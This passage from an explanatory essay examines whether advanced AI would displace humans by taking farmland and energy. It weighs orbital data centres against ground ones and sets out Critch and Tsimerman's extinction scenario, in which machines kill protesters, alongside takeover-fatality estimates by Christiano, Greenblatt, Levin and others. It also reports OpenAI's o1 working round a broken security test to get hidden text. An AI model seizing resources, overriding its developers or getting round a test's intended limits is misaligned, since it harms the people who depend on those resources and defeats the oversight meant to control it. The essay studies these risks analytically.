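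In the unintentional case, companies hand their correspondence to language models, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People come to see their robots as friends, and more and more places grant robots legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They become the main producers and consumers, and then most of the voters.

Farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other machine infrastructure. Food runs short, and pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions. Most of the remaining people die within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

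The story combines both kinds of displacement, though loss of farmland causes most of the harm. Physical displacement is possible if machines multiply as fast as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. If data centres' electricity use doubled every year, the solar panels needed to supply it would cover an area equal to all staple cropland in just under 11 years, rather than the 49 years estimated earlier.

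The political part of Critch and Tsimerman's scenario needs more justification. Moravec expected people to keep the vote and use it to tax machines, but in this scenario people give the vote to robots, which soon outnumber them. Governments could grant robots some protection without letting them vote or buy farmland. Critch and Tsimerman present the events as possibilities, not predictions, and deliberately leave out remedies.

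In the story, the machines also deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests", which is interference rather than competition for resources. Critch and Tsimerman still class the extinction as unintentional because most people die of hunger or other side effects. But the killing matters to the plot because hungry people could otherwise tear out the panels and replant the fields.

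## Resources beyond Earth and the cost of leaving humans theirs

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, machines cover the world's fields with solar panels and stay on Earth. Bardi proposes a treeline that would at first separate deserts from wetter regions, but expects AI to then find better conditions in space. Most of the machines would move there, leaving people most of the Earth's surface.

The main attraction of space is steady sunlight. In an orbit that avoids the Earth's shadow, a panel continuously receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, roughly seven times the average of about 200 that Bardi gives for the best sites on Earth. Bardi thinks the effective advantage is ten- or fifteenfold but doesn't show how. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that a panel in orbit produces only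 three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

AI in space would still need metals. The Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium, and asteroids have iron and nickel that machines could collect without lifting them off Earth. Bardi expects AI to keep some mines and solar farms near the equator for materials that are scarce elsewhere, perhaps copper, and to leave people the temperate and polar regions. About 40 per cent of people now live in the tropics, so even this friendly division could displace many of them unless the mines and solar farms stayed small.

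Bardi also thinks AI would have a reason to keep the Earth's climate stable, because living cells might make some organic compounds better than any factory in space. This is speculation, but the move into orbit has begun on a very small scale.

### What had reached orbit by late 2026

On 1 October 2026 Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Google is testing how well the chips withstand the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. The experiments will last a year, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia chip, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites has run a language model in orbit. By comparison, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has about 770,000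 chips.

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centres under the name Starmind. Each will measure 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If each ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

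The licence doesn't show that this will happen soon. SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy its first satellite, and must deploy a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million.

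Suppliers are taking orbital data centres seriously. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, list nine planned constellations of orbital data centres. They also note that SpaceX told the FCC that its plans were a necessary step for humanity's future, while warning investors that the technology was unproven and might not be commercially viable.

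### What it costs to compute in orbit

Forethought compared the cost of running one gigawatt of compute for five years on the ground and in orbit. Each total includes $25.6 billion for chips and the equipment around them.

| Location and power supply | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off the grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
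| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. To bring that down to $100, SpaceX would have to use each Starship booster and upper stage about ten times. By early 2026 it had flown Starship 11 times but had not reused an upper stage. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment than today's.

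Broken chips cannot be replaced in orbit, so Forethought assumes that a satellite would lose 9 per cent of its remaining compute each year, or about 38 per cent over five years. Its estimates include the extra equipment needed to compensate. It concludes that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030 but could credibly take much of the new capacity built in the 2030s.

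In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is less optimistic, calculating that a satellite would weigh about 40 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its computers. To compete with data centres on the ground, the satellite would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. A dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs several times that, not including the satellite itself.

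Much of the disagreement is about weight per kilowatt. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, assumes 10 kilograms. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses that figure to estimate that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. With Turyshev's figure, it would cost $8 billion. Either amount is modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion that van Berkel gives for building a gigawatt data centre on Earth, so the launch price matters more than which weight estimate is right.

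Van Berkel also expects most training of the largest models to stay on the ground. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and laser links between satellites carry far less than the cables in a data centre. Answering users' requests needs less communication and might work in orbit.

### Cooling and launches

Critics often cite cooling as the fatal problem, because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, under the same law that governs how a planet cools:

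P = A × σT⁴

Here P is the heat lost in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres, T is the radiator's temperature, and σ is the same constant as before. At 27°C each square metre radiates about 460 watts, so a 100-kilowatt satellite needs at least 218 square metres of radiating surface. A flat panel that radiates from both sides needs half that area. The solar panels for the same satellite would cover about 250 square metres by van Berkel's estimate, and more by Turyshev's.

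Hotter radiators could be smaller. Van Berkel assumes radiators at 370 kelvins (97°C), the temperature at which Musk says AI chips are designed to operate. That would more than halve the area. But Forethought points out that modern chips slow down at around 85°C. It assumes radiators at 20 to 40°C and still finds that cooling makes up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. Nobody has flown radiators of this kind on the necessary scale. If they work, an orbital data centre would send most of its heat directly into space and use very little of the Earth's capacity to shed heat.

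Launch capacity is a tighter limit. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough to add about half a gigawatt of compute, or roughly half of Colossus 2. In Forethought's fastest scenario, orbital data centres reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which would require SpaceX to launch more than 10,000 times a year.

Orbital data centres also affect the atmosphere. Satellites in low orbit last about five years and then burn up. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year. The aluminium oxide they released warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 degrees, but it weakened the springtime ozone hole. If a million two-tonne satellites each lasted five years, 400,000 tonnes would burn up each year. The atmosphere is part of the human habitat, so AI in orbit would not be completely separate from people.

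### What a second supply does to competition

If AI gets a large supply of energy in space, whether this helps people depends on what AI then does on Earth, as the earlier example of mice and voles shows. The mice can live on either acorns or beechnuts. If a neighbouring wood always has enough beechnuts for them, they don't need acorns. But if they still eat acorns whenever they find them, they can reduce the acorn level almost to zero without declining themselves, and a squirrel that lives only on acorns would starve.

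In the same way, sunlight in space could reduce AI's R* for land on Earth to zero. AI could then keep taking land even when the shortage would stop the growth of an AI population that depended on it. Like the refuges described earlier, the boundary between Earth and space protects people only if the stronger competitor stays on its own side.

How AI's owners would use the land depends on what they are short of. If factories can't make enough solar panels, owners will put each panel where it earns the most, which could well be in orbit once launches are cheap. If panels are plentiful, owners will also put them in any field where they earn more than they cost, even if panels in orbit earn five times as much.

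It also matters that AI can reach resources on Earth first. A developer can lease a field today, but orbit is still too expensive. Even if launches cost $250 per kilogram, a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would cost $10.6 billion more over five years than one on the grid, or about 24 cents more per kilowatt-hour of electricity used. A government could close the gap by taxing data centres on the ground, as Moravec expected voters to do, or by reserving farmland for food. Laws may therefore be needed to protect the resources people need on Earth.

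### Four and a half parts in ten billion

People who aren't worried about AI sometimes argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent machines would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that the size of the solar system gives them no reason to spare it. The Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light:

share = r² / (4d²)

where r is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The result is roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, leaving a gap for the Earth would cost them only that share of their energy.

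Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because it is a small part of his wealth. An AI would similarly do slightly worse by leaving the gap, so it would need a reason to do so. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could produce more value with it than the AI could, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

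He adds that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, ignoring the energy lost in growing food. Even an AI confined to this planet could keep everyone alive if it wanted to.

This is a good answer to the argument from size, but it doesn't show that AI would have no reason to spare people. Yudkowsky presents it only as a reply to that argument.

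### Would any AI use all it could get?

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that at least one AI would keep taking sunlight until none was left, instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He gives several reasons to expect this. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Developers also train AI to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, for example, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another weakness in the test system, started the program itself and obtained the hidden text it was looking for. Yudkowsky also suggests that even an undemanding AI might find it easiest to build a demanding successor.

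The argument about developers is the most persuasive, and it resembles the reasoning behind the R* rule. Any unrestrained machine can use the sunlight that restrained ones leave and then multiply, so a single exception could be enough to take what the others left. Some people already aim to use all of the Sun's energy. SpaceX's application for the million satellites, quoted in a public notice by the FCC (2026), described them as a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power".

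The example of o1 is weaker because the model was persistent in a task with a definite end, which is different from wanting unlimited energy. The premise also assumes that nobody stops the exception. Governments or other AI systems might limit how much energy any one system can take, as fishing nations try to limit catches, though they have often failed.

People could lose the land they need long before anyone built a Dyson sphere, so even an AI that didn't want all the Sun's light could endanger them. The danger depends on three questions that have to be answered separately: whether sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, whether the AI would want to spare them, and whether it would do so while nearly all of its industry was still on Earth.

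### How little it might cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI in control of the world between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from delay, because it couldn't expand its industry as fast as possible while keeping the Earth livable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible threat than a Dyson sphere.

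A month is a small loss to an AI that plans far ahead. If it expected to use the resources of other stars for a billion years and valued every year equally, that month would be worth less than one part in ten billion of the total.

Even a weak preference matters when acting on it takes such a small share of resources. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. Christiano points out that most human societies would spend a much larger share of their income than that on all sorts of goals, such as protecting the environment or not killing people they mostly don't care about. He therefore thinks the important question is whether AI would care about people even slightly.

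Yudkowsky also puts the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth at less than a billionth, so the two sides largely agree that sparing people would take only a tiny share of AI's resources in the long run. They disagree about whether AI would have any reason to give up that share.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt develops the case for slight concern in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He agrees that if such systems had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But training might have given them some concern for people, or they might expect to meet other civilisations that would reward them for sparing humanity.

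Greenblatt's estimates all assume an AI takeover. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI would have at least a small motive of this kind, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. This gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that slight concern exists and is sufficient. After allowing for stronger concern and for killings during the takeover, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the numbers only summarise his judgement.

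Even if people survived, their lives might be grim, because an AI that cared about them only very slightly could let the oceans boil and keep them in a shelter. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive, though still probably less than a billionth of AI's resources.

Slight concern can mean two things. Someone who gives a thousandth of their income to a donkey sanctuary may keep giving that share when they become rich. An AI with this kind of concern, which Greenblatt's estimate depends on, would give up a billionth of its resources to spare the Earth. But someone who likes tea slightly less than coffee may never order tea, however rich they are. An AI with this second kind of concern would consider what else it could do with those resources. If it could reach billions of galaxies, a billionth of them would be at least one whole galaxy,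 which it might easily prefer to sparing the Earth.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI would leave people as they are even if it really cared about them. He points out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a weak preference about humans might likewise create something human-like that fit that preference better than existing people do. This objection is serious if the AI cares about some feature of people, such as their approval, but weaker if it cares about what people want. A visitor who respected the inhabitants of another planet would leave them alone instead of improving them. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce, if any.

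Levin, another writer on AI risk, objects that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were going to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin therefore thinks AI is unlikely to kill billions but let the rest live, and gives only an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die. Conditional on a takeover, Levin's figures imply that about 89 per cent of people would die, compared with Greenblatt's 50.

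This brings in interference, which the R* rule leaves out. Exploitation could provoke a war, and the war could kill people who would have survived the loss of resources. The objection is strongest when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A much more powerful AI could probably disarm people and guard them with little effort, so if it cared enough to spare them in peacetime, it might also restrain them instead of killing them. Levin adds that today's AI systems often misbehave in erratic ways, and an erratic AI might not weigh the consequences at all.

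### While the industry is still on Earth

The estimates of a billionth or less include resources that AI could reach only after leaving the Earth. Before then, sparing people would take a much larger share. The nine staple crops considered earlier cover about 5 per cent of the world's land, so an AI population limited to the Earth's land would have to give up about 50 million times the share in Christiano's higher estimate to leave those fields alone.

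Limiting waste heat would require an even larger sacrifice. Davidson and Hadshar consider 1,000- to 10,000-fold growth in energy use possible, but only about hundredfold growth would keep warming to between one and three degrees. An AI that kept the planet livable would have to give up 90 to 99 per cent of the energy it could otherwise use on Earth, or get it in space. Industry would have to double another three to seven times to make up the difference. Christiano guesses that doing this without ruining the Earth would take an extra month.

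Even a month could be decisive if several AI systems were competing. If industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would end up about 6 per cent smaller than a rival that didn't. If industry doubled every month, the AI that paused would be half the size of its rival. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the total. Greenblatt lists an industrial race among the cases in which slight concern for humans would fail to protect them, unless the competitors could agree to slow down together. Another such case is an impatient AI. If it valued each year half as much as the year before, it would also lose about 6 per cent by waiting a month.

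Resources in space may not become available soon enough to relieve the pressure on Earth's. If data centres' electricity use doubled every year from 2025, the solar panels needed to supply it would cover an area equal to all staple cropland by about 2036. SpaceX's licence requires it to launch only a tenth of its satellites by November 2035. At 100 kilowatts each, those satellites would supply about 90 terawatt-hours a year, and the panels on the ground would by then be producing several thousand times as much. SpaceX could launch faster than required, and an AI industry growing at that pace would presumably build rockets faster too, but it would have to build them on Earth, using Earth's metals and energy.

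People also have the most influence over the outcome during this period. AI still depends on them to make and repair its hardware, and governments can still tax it, reserve farmland and limit rocket launches. An AI that had already spread through the solar system could spare the Earth and give up almost nothing, but by then people would have little power to make it do so.
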